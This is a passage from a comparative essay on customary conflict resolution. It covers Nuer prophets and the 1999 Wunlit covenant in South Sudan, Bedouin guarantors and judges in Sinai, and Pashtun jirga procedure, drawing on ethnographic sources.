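The doctrine did not fully persuade people. One western Dinka elder said that every death created a duty of revenge except one God had caused, by lightning or illness, because nobody knows where God lives. Commanders did not always act as if they believed the doctrine either. When fighting broke out in the capital, Juba, in December 2013, two Nuer generals deserted the government after learning that soldiers had killed their close relatives there. Hutchinson and Pendle interpret the desertions as a declaration of blood feud against the government,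 although both men may also have had political motives.

Money was another difficulty. Hutchinson and Pendle explain that it makes a poor substitute for a sacrificial cow because it has no blood or breath and cannot reproduce.

### Two prophets

As the government failed to protect people or settle their feuds, some Nuer turned to prophets, people possessed by a divinity. Hutchinson and Pendle compare the two most powerful prophets then living among the western Nuer.

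Gatdeang Dit inherited his divinity, Deng, from his father and grandfather, and Dinka honour Deng as well. He judges a killing by who attacked first, whether the victim was Nuer, Dinka or Arab. He teaches that Deng never supports the side that fires the first shot and does not tolerate killing the wounded or captured. His home at Koani is a sanctuary open to anyone. In 2008 Dinka raiders took between two and three thousand cattle, most of them his, and he forbade his followers to retaliate. When President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, came to see him, Gatdeang pointed to the calves the raiders had left without their mothers and told him to take those too. Kiir sent ten policemen and two battalions to protect the area, and the policemen stayed.

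Nyachol, a prophet of the divinity Maani, emerged in 2010 after Dinka raiders attacked her village. She insists that killing another Nuer pollutes the killer, who must be purified and pay compensation before he can join her community. But she does not apply this rule to killing Dinka. In late 2012 she blessed a large raid on the Luac Dinka in return for an attack in which she said they had killed more than forty women and children. Her followers believed that the ashes she gave them would stop bullets.

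Hutchinson and Pendle report that conflicts among Nuer in Nyachol's area fell steeply after 2010, though they give no figures. Local chiefs sent her difficult cases, and she threatened people with Maani's punishment if they did not comply. She also had several thousand armed young men behind her. When the state governor ordered her arrest, the local commissioner did not carry it out because he feared her followers, though he did not believe in Maani. Nyachol therefore had much more coercive power than a leopard-skin chief, and it is unclear how much of the peace among her followers came from fear of pollution.

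Gatdeang had armed protection too, but his position depended more on his ties to both sides of the conflict. He had married thirty Dinka women. When civil war returned in 2013, the opposition's chief negotiator was his son-in-law, and the commander of the government's troops in the state capital was his nephew. In early 2015 his sanctuary was still free of violence, which Hutchinson and Pendle attribute largely to leaders on both sides who had a personal interest in protecting him. This is good evidence for Gluckman's argument that ties between feuding groups restrain the feud, although here they protected one man's home and did not end the war.

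### The Wunlit conference

In Evans-Pritchard's account, compensation for killings was paid only within a tribe, but the colonial courts extended it even to killings between Nuer and Dinka. By the 1940s the government had set up border courts and annual meetings of chiefs, and Nuer in one province began to speak of their relations with Dinka as an occasional feud instead of a war. These arrangements depended on a single government ruling both sides. Some Nuer chiefs explained that border chiefs could meet only when the government was at peace with itself.

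That condition failed in 1991, when Machar broke with the SPLA's leader, John Garang, a Dinka. Both men's forces attacked civilians who supported the other side. The fighting emptied more than a hundred villages along the Nuer–Dinka border west of the Nile.

The New Sudan Council of Churches, a body of Protestant and Catholic churches in rebel-held areas, began the peace process. Much of this account comes from Human Rights Watch's *The Wunlit Nuer-Dinka Reconciliation Process, 1999*, which includes eyewitness observation. In June 1998 the council brought eight chiefs from the two peoples to Lokichokkio in Kenya. It then flew chiefs to each other's territory, journeys they could not have made safely on foot. Their hosts slaughtered bulls for them, and one chief had his feet washed. The main conference met from 27 February to 8 March 1999 at Wunlit, a village in Dinka country near the border.

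The council had no soldiers and needed the consent of men who commanded them. Ryle and Johnson (2021) explain in *What Happened at Wunlit?* that Garang and Machar both opposed the idea at first, because neither could control the conference. They came under pressure from public opinion and from senior figures in the SPLA, including Salva Kiir, then its chief of staff. SPLA troops guarded the site, and the organisers kept the location secret because they feared that the government in Khartoum would bomb it. Machar sent a delegation without an invitation, and the organisers let its members listen but not speak.

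The Wunlit conference opened with the sacrifice of a white bull, the Mabior. Dinka and Nuer spiritual leaders stood around it and asked it to take away the bad blood between their peoples. Kane explains that for many participants such a bull carried a message to God and to the dead, and killing it was a threat to anyone who broke the peace. One chief warned that "Mabior will take revenge on anyone who revives these conflicts." The threat resembled the leopard-skin chief's curse, except that it applied to both peoples equally rather than to one bereaved family. Many Christians could take part because they understood the sacrifice in their own terms, for instance as a parallel to the death of Christ.

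Each county's three representatives then had ninety minutes to describe, without interruption, what the other side had done to them. Ryle and Johnson trace this to a shared Nuer and Dinka belief that peace is possible only when everyone knows all the wrongs. This probably helped people save face, since neither side had to admit its wrongs without hearing the other admit its own.

Working groups drafted resolutions on cattle raiding, abandoned villages, abducted women and children, grazing and trade. Abducted women who had been unmarried could stay with their abductors only if they said in front of their relatives that they wanted to. The covenant also proposed a way of keeping the peace on the grazing border, according to *Wunlit Dinka Nuer Covenant and Resolutions* in the PA-X database of peace agreements. Tearfund's *Historic peacemaking moves* reports that 318 community leaders witnessed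 the covenant.

Nobody paid compensation at Wunlit. One chief proposed that the two sides exchange cattle, in line with a 1978 agreement, but the others thought there were too many dead. It was also unclear who should pay. A chief wanted to know whether the Nuer at the conference could answer for a Nuer section that had raided his people only days before. He told a story about some birds who had committed a murder and asked a bat to contribute to the blood money, saying that the bat was one of them.

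The results were quick. Between five and six thousand Dinka traders reportedly walked into Nuer country with goods on their heads, the two peoples grazed their cattle together, and many people went back to their villages. In September 1999 the council held a follow-up conference, and PA-X records a detailed agreement, dated that month, on missing people, abductees and stolen cattle.

The Rift Valley Institute, which published Ryle and Johnson's oral history, judges that the peace mostly lasted until the violence of December 2013, but the exceptions were substantial. The Dinka raid on Nyachol's village, the later attack that killed women and children, and her followers' retaliatory raid all happened before then, among groups from the region the covenant covered. The raid on Gatdeang's cattle is a weaker counterexample, because his section of the Nuer had hardly taken part in Wunlit. The border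 courts also did not resume regular work. In 2010 a Dinka family from east of the Nile did receive thirty-one cattle from western Nuer for a dead fisherman, but only after travelling to Nuer country and threatening revenge.

It is also hard to say how much the conference contributed to the peace. Human Rights Watch notes that the churches began west of the Nile because chiefs there had responded more readily, and that they would hold a meeting only where both sides were committed. Wunlit was therefore a favourable case. A similar conference planned for the east bank in 2000, at Lirliir, failed, partly because Machar opposed it. Garang and Machar reconciled soon after another church-led conference in 2001, which Kane thinks helped to bring them together. Their conflict then put less pressure on the local peace. Wunlit may have contributed to that reconciliation and then benefited from it.

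The mediators also had something to gain. In a later book, Pendle describes how chiefs, prophets, priests and diplomats in South Sudan used peace-making to build their own authority. At Wunlit, the chiefs and churchmen recovered some of the standing they had lost to the commanders.

A 2014 case shows that chiefs could sometimes act even when the two sides had no common government. Nuer youths killed a Dinka hunter near the front line of the new civil war. His mother's family was Nuer, and his relatives crossed the line to ask for compensation because they did not want to lose that connection. The killer's family refused at first, arguing that the war had cancelled the obligation. The local opposition official wanted nothing to do with the case, so the chiefs met in secret, away from their usual tree, and ruled that the family must pay.

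### Compensation among the Lou Nuer today

Ngeprial's *Dispute Management through Cattle Compensation Among the Nuer in Greater Akobo*, a recent post for an organisation that advises aid agencies in South Sudan, describes a system that the Lou Nuer in the east still use. The killer's family moves to a neutral clan that the victim's family respects. Elders of that clan tell the bereaved that the killer's side is ready to pay. Elders from both sides then question witnesses and settle the amount, which is about 100 cattle for an intentional killing, 51 for a death in an open communal fight and 35 for an accident. Of the 51, the victim's family and clan receive 44, the local authority receives five, and the earth priest takes one for himself and slaughters another.

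The work that Evans-Pritchard's chief did largely by himself now falls to several people.

| Task | 1930s, by Evans-Pritchard's account | Chiefs' courts, by Otim and Diu | Greater Akobo, by Ngeprial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the killer's side | Leopard-skin chief | Earth priest, until the hearing | Neutral clan |
| Reaching the terms | Chief, within custom | Head chief's court | Elders of both sides |
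| Purification | Chief | Earth priest | Earth priest |
| Pressure to pay | Fear of the victim's kin | Court order | Shame, exclusion, fear of revenge |

This division suggests that a settlement does not need one revered person to do everything, though somebody has to shelter the killer's side and carry the first offer. Confession still matters, because people expect a killer who hides his deed to sicken and die, and the priest must tell the victim's family about any killing confessed to him. Families will accept some money, but the community insists that at least 70 per cent of the payment be in cattle.

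Supporters of the system told Ngeprial that compensation settled about 80 per cent of cases from the 2018 conflict in Akobo. He does not say how many cases there were, how many families paid in full or whether anyone later took revenge, and supporters had reason to remember the successes. The post also lists criticisms, including that customary law has failed to restrain the armed youth known as the White Army and tends to treat cattle raids on other peoples, such as the Murle, as legitimate.

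## Bedouin judges, guarantors and reconciliation

In Bedouin law in Sinai, a guarantor pledges his honour that somebody else will pay. He is the main reason people comply with a ruling where there are no police. Among the Nuer, at least in Evans-Pritchard's account, no outsider guaranteed the rest when a family accepted twenty cattle on the promise of twenty more.

*What Is Honor?* (Stewart, 2000) describes Bedouin customary law, in Arabic *'urf*, as Stewart observed it between 1976 and 1982, when he lived among a tribe in the barren centre of the Sinai peninsula. Families there camped in twos and threes with their camels and goats. Israel then occupied the area but took no interest in it. No policeman ever came, and the Bedouin took none of their disputes with each other to an Israeli court. They settled them all under customary law, including cases of armed robbery and homicide.

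A Bedouin judge decides who is right, which the leopard-skin chief never did after a killing. Both sides choose the judge, one appears as plaintiff and the other as defendant, and he must find for one of them, so he is an arbitrator. Mediators work before the hearing to get the two sides to court, and afterward to soften his ruling.

### From the killing to the hearing

Bailey's *Bedouin law from Sinai & the Negev* (2009) draws on some forty years of research among the tribes. In a review of the book for SPME, an association of academics, Judaic studies professor Steven Bowman explains that a murdered man's relatives may kill the murderer, but the murderer or his kin can ask at any time for a truce so that the case can go to arbitration. If the other side agrees, the outcome binds both kin groups.

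Respected men from outside the quarrel carry the request. The research institute EIPSS says such a delegation is called *wisata* in Sinai and counts it among the four common practices of tribal law there. A first payment then secures the truce. In Jordan and Palestine both the truce and the payment are called *'atwa*, from a word for giving. Bailey's material on abduction shows how a first payment works. A man who carries off a woman usually has to send her father "the camel of abduction" so that the father does not set out after him. Up to three delegations may follow to open negotiations. The camel leaves the price unsettled, but it shows that the abductor admits he owes something, and it gives the father a reason, visible to his neighbours, for holding back. A truce payment after a killing presumably does the same for the dead man's brothers.

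These steps can go quickly. *Legal Traditions and State-Centered Law* (Dupret, 2005) recounts a case from Yemen in which a man of the Banu Matar killed a man of the Hamdan in a car accident. The victim's clan blocked the roads to retaliate, and many intermediaries stepped in. Within three days the clan had received compensation and the two sides had sacrificed bulls. The police and prosecutors took no part.

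The killer's side may also have to move away, a step called *jala*, or departure. Bowman says that exile can last until the matter is settled, sometimes for generations. Discover Sinai's blog post *Saving a Tribe’s Honour by the Bedouin Fire Test* (2023) describes a shooting after which trackers from an independent tribe found that the footprints did not lead to the settlement of the accused. The dead man's tribe still wanted revenge. The accused tribe's sheikh, his family and several other leaders went to live on a neutral tribe's land for many months while the two sides negotiated. The Israeli authorities ordered the move, so the story is weak evidence that kin leave without pressure from a state. But it does show that exile can uproot people whom nobody accused of firing the shot, whereas the Nuer sanctuary confined one man. The exiles had every reason to press for a settlement.

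Kin share liability because they share the danger, and some have tried to limit their liability. The tribal documents in *Legal documents from the Judean desert* (Layish, 2011) include a 1966 pact that reduced a tribe's liability for blood money, and a 1963 document in which a man dissociated himself from his blood group's liability on his own initiative.

The two sides then agree on a judge. Sinai has about twenty major tribes, and some specialise in particular kinds of dispute. According to *Triadic Legal Pluralism in North Sinai* (Revkin 2014), which is based on fieldwork in August 2013, the Bili tribe is known for judging cases of murder and assault, and the Bani 'Ugba for judging marital disputes. A judge from a specialist tribe has a reputation to maintain and usually has no relatives in the quarrel.

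If a defendant refuses to come to a hearing, the plaintiff may seize his property, often a vehicle or a camel, and hold it until he agrees to attend, a practice called *wisaga*. In one of Revkin's cases, from November 2012, two men of the Sawarka tribe claimed the same land, worth over a million Egyptian pounds. One of them took a truck that belonged to the other's relative. The judges told the truck's owner to make his relative attend or to sit for judgment in his place. So they accepted the seizure and used it to put pressure on the defendant through his family.

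Such seizures can lead to violence. In another case, from October 2013, men of the Sawarka seized a tractor after a man of the Tarabin claimed part ownership of it, and somebody beat the claimant. He sued for assault. The judges did not find the defendant guilty, because the claimant had used violence too, but they awarded the claimant 3,000 pounds and asked him to host the defendant the next day.

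At the hearing, the judge often has very little evidence of what happened. A leopard-skin chief seldom had this problem, since Nuer rarely denied what they had done. Branthoover (2023), in *Desert Justice*, a student article on the economics of Bedouin law, cites a murder trial that the writer Austin Kennett attended, where introducing a single witness took sixty oaths. The men who swear are always relatives of the party who calls the witness. Branthoover argues that the oaths are informative because each man risks his reputation, and relatives know one another well enough to judge the risk. This is plausible, but he has no data on how often the oaths were true, and relatives also have the strongest reason to lie.

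If there is no evidence, the parties may agree to the *bisha*, the ordeal by fire, in which the accused licks a red-hot piece of metal and a judge inspects his tongue. The exiled leaders' case ended with an agreement to hold one. The ordeal could end a dispute even though a burnt tongue doesn't show who fired a gun, because both tribes have agreed in advance to accept the result, and once everybody has seen it, each side has good reason to expect the other to stop. This is an unusually pure example of the coordination explanation, although the ordeal works better if people believe in it.

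### How a guarantor works

When A promises to pay B twenty camels, a third man, K, can guarantee the promise by telling B that it is in his *'ard* (honour) or his *wijh* (face), which here mean the same thing. If A does not pay, B turns to K, who must get A to pay or hand over the twenty camels himself. If K does neither, B may blacken his face, for example by flying a black flag beside a well, where everyone who comes for water will want to know whom it is meant for, or by calling on God in front of other people to blacken K.

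In Stewart's account, K dishonours himself by breaking his promise, and the flag is a public accusation that he has done so. K can still clear his name by paying. If he thinks the accusation is false, he can sue B before a judge of honour called a *mansad*. If K wins, he receives amends, which may be money, a public retraction or white flags set up in public places. If he neither pays nor wins his case within a reasonable time, he loses his honour, and people treat him as a man of no value.

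Stewart defines honour as the right to be respected as an equal. A man either has it or does not, and he can lose it. Stewart thinks only something of this kind can serve as security, because a creditor can be given the power to destroy a right but can't take over a debtor's feelings or opinion of himself.

B can therefore expect to be paid, even when A is dishonest and out of reach, as long as K values his standing more than twenty camels. The guarantee weakens when the debt is larger than K can afford, when K has little standing to lose, or when the people whose respect he needs never hear of the flag.

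Bedouin use guarantors in their most common form of contract and whenever they agree to go to trial. For a trial, the guarantor must make sure that his man appears on the day and obeys the ruling. In North Sinai, Revkin reports, the judges appoint a guarantor (*kafil*) for each side, usually a prominent tribal elder. Stewart says that the guarantor must "induce" a defaulter to meet his obligation, but does not list what he may do to him. An elder can at least shame the man before his relatives, who share his liability and have their own reasons to make him pay.

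Bedouin very rarely blacken anyone. As with the Nuer chief's curse, this could mean either that people fear the threat or that it is empty. But Bedouin keep asking for guarantors in ordinary contracts, which suggests that the threat works, since creditors could stop asking if they found guarantors useless. The chief's curse over an ox can't be tested this way, because the bereaved family does not choose to have it.

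The same idea extends to testimony. According to a review of Bailey's book in The Jerusalem Post, a defendant whose word carries little weight can have a friend put up money in place of an oath. If the defendant turns out to have lied, he repays four times the sum. The reviewer doubts that this can ensure honesty, and the penalty applies only if someone discovers the lie.

Stewart found a close parallel in late medieval Europe. A German nobleman who wanted a loan could pledge his honour, and if he did not repay, the contract let the creditor publish a defamatory letter, often with a crude picture. One such picture, from about 1490, shows a man hanging upside down because he had broken his promise to act as someone's guarantor. Another, from 1542, attacks four of the five noblemen who had guaranteed a duke's two guarantors, which shows that creditors could ask for guarantors of guarantors.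 Stewart thinks the practice arose independently at least twice. If he is right, a guarantee does not require Bedouin culture, though it does seem to require standing that everyone recognises and a public way to take it away.

### The threat of violence

Bailey's book has one chapter on honour and "private might" and another on the role of private violence in achieving justice. According to the reviews, he sees a kin group's ability to hurt its enemies as part of how the law works. With no government to protect him, a man needs others to know that his relatives will act if somebody wrongs him. Elders and other respected men try to limit the violence so that it does not spread, and kin groups weigh their options carefully because they lose men when they fight.

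Branthoover, relying on Kennett and Bailey, adds that custom tolerates the killing of a man accused of murder if he refuses to come to trial or to pay the fine. If so, the accused must choose between a hearing, where he might be acquitted, and the risk that the dead man's relatives will kill him. Neither the judge nor the delegation threatens him, but he would probably take them less seriously if the relatives were harmless. This supports the enforcement explanation.

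Violence has a smaller place in Stewart's account of honour. Among the Bedouin, only sexual offences against honour permit a violent response, and even then violence does not restore honour as a duel did for a European gentleman. A man whose daughter has been seduced may, with his male-line relatives, beat the seducer and seize property, but only a judgment from a *mansad* restores his honour. This does not contradict Bailey's claim that relatives may avenge a death, because a killing is a different matter from an offence against honour.

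Stewart and Bailey do seem to differ about insults. Stewart says that no insult or blow from another man can endanger a Bedouin's honour, even if the victim lets the matter drop. According to the reviewers, Bailey thinks a Bedouin must protect his reputation for strength or invite attack. Both could be right if *'ard* means a man's legal standing, which is separate from his reputation for strength. A man who ignored a blow would then keep his right to respect but still look like an easy target, and the explanation from saving face would apply more to his reputation than to his *'ard*.

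How much violence contributes is hard to measure, because violence and guarantors usually occur together. One could compare creditors from strong and weak families who had equally good guarantors. If both groups collected equally often, the guarantor's pledge would be the main reason debtors paid. Neither Stewart nor the reviews of Bailey make this comparison.

### The reduced fine and the reconciliation

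Compensation for a death can be large. Revkin records a case from 2010 in which a Sawarka driver accidentally killed a seven-year-old Ermilat girl. The case took two months, and the judges awarded her side the value of 100 camels in money. Injuries and insults also have prices in camels, which people may pay in Egyptian, Israeli or Jordanian currency.

The winner often receives much less than the judge awards. As soon as the judge has ruled, neutral men of honour approach the winner and ask him to reduce the fine. Bowman says that the winner usually agrees, to preserve his honour and theirs. Bailey quotes a saying that "getting justice is for reputation, not for filling the belly." The reviewer in The Jerusalem Post says that winners give up most of the award in most cases.

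A winner who reduces his award at the notables' request resembles the Nuer family that accepted cattle to honour the chief. He gives way to the notables after a judge has publicly declared him right, so nobody can take the concession for weakness. The loser pays a sum he may be able to afford, which makes default less likely. A large award that both sides expect the winner to reduce can therefore be more useful than a moderate one. Because of these reductions, a list of awards would greatly overstate what families paid, as the Nuer tariff did.

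The last step is reconciliation, or *sulh*, in which the two sides make peace in public. Among Yemeni tribes it may involve the slaughter of bulls. In the tractor case it was a meal or a visit at the home of the man who had been beaten. Palquest's *Palestinian Informal Justice* attributes compliance largely to the public nature of settlements, and it describes the aim as repairing relations among everyone the injury affected. A public ceremony could encourage compliance even if no one has forgiven the killer, because witnesses can later shame a family that breaks its word, and each family learns that the other has committed itself in front of the same people.

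### Distant groups, small families and women

Emrys Peters, an anthropologist who studied the Bedouin of Cyrenaica in eastern Libya, held that feuds between distant groups do not end. Evans-Pritchard thought much the same about the larger sections of a Nuer tribe. One reason may be that guarantees work less well at a distance. A black flag hurts K only if it reaches people whose respect he needs, so it should hurt less the farther away the creditor lives.

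But distance alone does not decide whether a dispute is settled. The girl's family and the driver's belonged to different tribes, as did the two sides in the tractor case, and both disputes ended in a judgment. Tribes in North Sinai shared roads, towns and a set of known judges, so in practice they may have been close to one another. Peters's claim is most convincing for groups that share none of these. Bowman's remark that exile can last for generations suggests that some cases in Sinai and the Negev also remained unsettled.

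Small kin groups are at a disadvantage at several stages. They can't credibly threaten revenge, and they have fewer men to share a fine. If a witness to a murder needs sixty oaths from relatives, a family with twenty adult men cannot supply them. A small family may also find it harder to persuade a prominent elder to risk his honour for one of its members. The rule that the parties must consent to a judge protects small families less than it seems to, because a strong family that dislikes the likely outcome can keep refusing for longer. How often weak families lose a just claim is unknown, but weak Nuer lineages had the same problem.

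Women have even less control over the process. Stewart states that every adult man has honour unless he has lost it, and that women have none. A woman therefore has no honour to pledge. Bowman says that only men function in the law. If a man seduces a woman, the law treats this as an offence against her father, brothers and other male-line relatives, even if she is married. Her relatives bring the case, and the court restores their honour.

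This gives women some protection. Bedawi, a website about Sinai's Bedouin, reports that an offence against a woman carries four times the penalty of the same offence against a man. But the law protects her through relatives whose wishes may differ from hers. In one of Revkin's cases, a woman's father had spent twenty years in prison. The grandfather who raised her had agreed to her marriage, and she had children. When her father was released, he demanded that the marriage be dissolved. The judge dissolved it and ordered her husband to pay 260,000 pounds. The couple later remarried, which suggests that they had not wanted the dissolution.

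A settlement that keeps the peace between two families can thus harm a member of one of them. Counts of settled disputes don't measure this harm, because they record only whether the men at the hearing stopped fighting.

### Settlement beside state courts

In a 1987 review of the literature, Stewart wrote of tribal law in its historical forms that "in a few decades, it will almost all be gone." Dupret agrees that the law Stewart meant, untouched by any state, was disappearing. But he doubts that such a law ever existed, and he argues that customary settlement has adapted. In Dupret's cases, officials and customary judges work together, sometimes on the same bench.

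One Egyptian vendetta had lasted four years and killed more than a dozen people by 1986, when the interior minister jailed the leaders of both families. After a couple of days the families began to negotiate, with help from policemen and members of the state judiciary, and agreed to a customary court. Both sides handed weapons to the police and deposited 40,000 pounds each. The court had twelve members, including the minister of culture, and was led by the sheikh of al-Azhar, Egypt's leading Islamic institution. It ruled after two days, and both families accepted. Pashtun jirgas also take deposits, and Branthoover says that parties to a Bedouin arbitration pay the maximum fine in advance and the winner gets his back. But in this case the jailing was probably more important than the deposits. The state forced the families to seek a settlement, and the customary court gave them a ruling that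 both could accept with dignity.

Officials can also encourage a settlement by offering to drop charges. After an insult to a woman led to a confrontation in a village in Upper Egypt, the police arrested twenty-two people. Eight conciliators, among them two lawyers and a regional secretary of the ruling party, persuaded the police to release the prisoners and suspend proceedings in return for a settlement. They announced their decision five hours after they began questioning the participants. In a 1988 document from Edfu, two men authorised a council to decide a land dispute, with a fine of 10,000 pounds for breaking its decision.

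The state does not leave every killing to customary judges. After an ambush in Upper Egypt killed twenty-two people in 2002, a criminal court sentenced six men of the rival family to death.

In Palestine, governments have both used and distorted customary settlement. The British set up tribal courts in the Beersheba district, appointed their judges, and sometimes released prisoners to ease reconciliation. After 1948, Jordan's legal and administrative rules in the West Bank encouraged people to settle disputes outside the courts. Egyptian administrators in Gaza endorsed rulings by tribal judges, which people often found cheaper and quicker than official ones. The Palestinian Authority founded a department of tribal affairs in November 1994. Palquest, the source for this history, says that Palestinians in Israel and the occupied territories also used customary settlement to avoid Israeli institutions,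 while Israel used it to cultivate local intermediaries. It does not report how many disputes were settled.

INSS's *Governance in the Negev?* argues that Bedouin tribes in southern Israel run an independent system of governance alongside the state's. Tribal and state systems can also connect, as when the parties to a 1978 tribal award, included in Layish's documents from the Judean desert, registered it with a notary.

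This mixture makes it hard to tell what a mediator achieved without force. A family in Egypt may settle under customary law because of the police, the threat of revenge or its guarantor's honour, and the record of the settlement will look the same in each case.

### The Sharia courts of North Sinai

After the 2011 uprising removed Hosni Mubarak, police authority in North Sinai weakened. Self-taught judges associated with Salafism, an ultraconservative Islamic movement, had settled disputes in private homes since the 1990s, and they now opened at least fourteen public courthouses. Litigants came voluntarily.

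The new courts claimed to have taken over 75 per cent of the cases that Egypt's official courts once handled. The figure covers only cases from the official courts, so it doesn't show that three quarters of Bedouin disputes left the tribal judges. Revkin interviewed two Sharia judges, four tribal judges, and some lawyers and litigants, but no state officials, and she gives no independent count.

She does explain why people had lost confidence in the tribal judges. Under Mubarak the government paid them salaries, created hundreds of new sheikhs loyal to the regime, and in 2006 put up a tent for their hearings in a government compound in Arish, the provincial capital. Many Bedouin thought these men had helped the government take their land. Fees in a single case could reach 50,000 pounds, about $7,000 at the time. The Sharia judges charged nothing and said the tribal judges took bribes, though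 as competitors they had an interest in saying so. As early as 1984, long before the uprising, a Bedouin had told an anthropologist that the sheikhs were "nothing but government brown noses".

| | Tribal judges | Sharia judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the parties | Fees, up to 50,000 pounds in a case | None |
| Parties in Revkin's five sample cases | Members of tribes on both sides in all five | At least one side from outside the tribes in all five |
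| Reluctant defendants | Seizure of property | No comparable means |
| Making a ruling hold | Guarantors, pressure from the tribe, some help from officials | Prior consent, pressure from Salafi neighbourhood groups |

The samples suggest that the Sharia courts did more than take over the tribal judges' work. Many of the courts' litigants lived in Arish and belonged to no tribe, so they would have had less use for a tribal judge. Women won two of the five Sharia cases, one over an inheritance and one over a divorce. Five Sharia cases from one courthouse are too few to show a pattern, but Revkin names no woman as a party in any of the five tribal cases.

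The Sharia courts had trouble with serious violence. They mostly heard cases of assault, divorce and land, while tribal courts commonly heard murders. Revkin attributes this to the difficulty of making defendants submit and enforcing judgments. The Sharia judges tried to use guarantors as the tribal courts did, but they had no strong ties to the tribes, so a guarantor who failed them risked less damage to his reputation. One exception was a 2012 case in which three brothers had beaten a man to death. The court converted each brother's ten-year prison term into money at 20,000 pounds a year, for a total of 600,000 pounds, and added the value of 100 female camels.

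This is some of the better evidence that guarantors matter, because tribal judges and Sharia courts worked in the same province at the same time, and the Sharia courts, which lacked effective guarantors, took fewer of the hardest cases. But tribal judges had other advantages that weaken the comparison. They could get officials to enforce some rulings, and they had handled murders for generations. The Sharia courts also didn't last long enough for a fair test. After the military coup of July 2013, the new government curtailed them, and in September it arrested two of their leading judges on charges of inciting terrorist attacks.

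## The Pashtun jirga and its means of enforcement

Bedouin rely on guarantors, but in a serious case Pashtun judges take property from each side as security before the hearing. A side that rejects the final decision loses what it handed over. The jirga, where Pashtun men meet as equals, also decides matters other than disputes, such as how to repair an irrigation channel.

The anthropologist Thomas Barfield gives a full account of the procedure in *Afghan Customary Law and Its Relationship to Formal Judicial Institutions* (2003). He relies mostly on Alef-Shah Zadran, who studied disputes among the Zadran Pashtuns of Paktia, in eastern Afghanistan, in the 1970s. Zadran collected individual cases with their dates, which Evans-Pritchard did not do for Nuer killings, and several of Zadran's cases ended badly.

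### How a case reaches the judges

Among Pashtuns the right to punish a killer belongs to the victim's relatives, and revenge (*badal*) is a matter of honour for all of them. A family looks weak if it accepts payment too quickly or reports the killing to the government. Prison doesn't settle the matter, because people expect the family to kill the murderer when he comes out unless the two sides have made peace by then.

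A dispute can reach a jirga in three ways. If nobody is fighting, the two sides may ask for one. After a violent clash, men from other lineages or villages may come uninvited and propose a truce (*tiga*, literally "stone"). A weak man can also sacrifice a sheep at the entrance to a powerful man's house, which obliges the owner to help him get justice. People who want to stay out of a quarrel try to stop the petitioner before he kills the sheep, so custom can put pressure on the mediator as well as the disputants.

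Barfield says a truce is hard to refuse when influential men propose it, or when they propose it in the name of religion. But outsiders usually step in only if they fear the trouble will spread. A quarrel over forest or pasture can start a war between whole groups, so it may attract mediators sooner than a string of revenge killings between two families.

The mediator need not be a stranger. In 1941 two men on a hunting trip fought over an exhausted partridge, and the one from Almara village died of a beating. His brothers went to the other man's village, Ismaelkhel, shot him on his way to dawn prayers, and fled home, chased by armed men. The pursuers relented when the Almara elders told them that the man they were avenging had killed someone the day before. An influential man of Ismaelkhel then put a Quran on his head to show he would mediate. He talked to both sides, judged the two deaths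 equivalent, and asked everyone to go home and bury their dead. The man shot at dawn was the mediator's servant. By the Nuer rule the mediator would have been too close to the victim, but his loss may have helped him, since nobody in Ismaelkhel could say that he was giving up only other people's revenge.

### Judges, deposits and feasts

In a small quarrel within one lineage, the two sides need only agree on two local elders, while a wider quarrel may need up to ten. The elders sit with the disputants in a small jirga (a *maraka*), question both sides, investigate the facts themselves and propose a solution. In a village assembly, everyone sits in a circle so that nobody takes precedence, and the members decide by consensus. A man who disagrees must leave, because anyone who stays is committed to the result.

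In minor cases the elders only mediate, using jokes, proverbs and appeals to forgiveness. When a case involves serious injury or valuable land, they may demand the power to decide it (*wak*), and so become arbitrators. Each side then provides a deposit (*baramta*), which might be weapons, carpets or cash, or land in a grave case. If the two sides refuse to meet or cannot agree on judges, each appoints its own, and the two sets of judges argue the case and must reach a common decision.

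Either side can reject the ruling (*prikra*) as crooked, and the case then goes to a larger panel. If there is a third panel, it has four times as many judges as the first (eight if the case began with two), drawn from lineages and clans across the region. An objector can instead demand that the judges swear before God that their verdict was honest, but he must pay each of them for the oath, about $20 in the 1970s. According to the peace-studies website Irenees, judges fall into disrepute and have to pay if a second jirga finds that they applied custom wrongly. If judges do face this penalty in practice, they have a reason to follow established custom even when one family is more powerful.

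Appeals cost money because the two sides take turns feeding the judges for as long as they stay. Two elders expect chicken and rice, while a large panel expects at least a sheep a day, and the hearing can last for weeks or months. Zadran recorded one man who slaughtered oxen to impress the judges. His opponent felt he had to match him, and together they provided enough meat for the whole village. A disputant can seldom pay for this alone, so he turns to his wider family, who then have their own reason to tell him to settle. Distant relatives also argued for peace among the Nuer, but they did not have to pay for the talks.

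When judges cannot discover what happened, they may ask for an oath on the Quran, or for an ordeal in which the accused carries red-hot iron for seven paces with only paper to protect his hand. In 1950 a jirga in Paktia put thirteen men accused of theft through a boiling-water ordeal, and all thirteen blistered. The judges believed that four of them were innocent, so they discarded the ordeal as unreliable. An ordeal like the Bedouin fire test can therefore fail to end a dispute when the judges do not believe the result.

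### Blood money, a bride and an apology

When two families end a blood feud, the judges set a price for the death (*nake*). In Paktia in the 1970s this was traditionally 60,000 afghanis, or about $1,200. The killer's family also gave two sheep as a payment for shame (*sharm*), apologised, and gave the victim's family an unmarried girl as a bride.

A bride in that region cost a groom's family between 50,000 and 100,000 afghanis, so the girl was worth roughly as much as the cash. According to Barfield, the girl replaces the lost life, and her marriage makes the families in-laws, which should discourage further killing. The Nuer used compensation cattle to marry a wife for the dead man, but she did not come from the killer's family. The Pashtun custom creates the kind of tie that Gluckman thought restrained feuds. Sometimes the judges arrange for each side to give brides to the other, which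 families accept more easily because neither side's honour is in question.

The apology is part of a wider custom, *nanawati*, in which a person goes to someone stronger to ask for protection, help or pardon. In a settlement, the killer's side asks the victim's family for forgiveness. The family may fear that taking money will make it look weak, but the request treats it as the stronger side, even if it is not, and so it can accept. A man of religion among the mediators can also help by saying that any sacrifice is made to please God and not the opponent. These steps strongly support the face-saving explanation, because they only make sense if the family cares how its acceptance looks to others.

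Judges also help the losing side save face. In 1963 a man who could not repay a loan sold the lender a field, in front of witnesses but without a registered title. By 1975 the land had risen greatly in value, and the seller and his brothers wanted it back. The judges let the lender keep the field but told him to give the seller 10,000 afghanis.

### What happens to a family that refuses

Whether the jirga is coercive depends on what a family suffers for refusing it, and the descriptions differ.

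| Account | What stands behind a ruling | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Barfield | Hosting costs, loss of the deposit, public disgrace, ostracism; no power to fine or imprison | Mainly Zadran's fieldwork in one province |
| Irenees | Boycott by the whole village, a payment called *nagha*, and for the worst violation the burning of the offender's house | A short summary of Pashtun custom |

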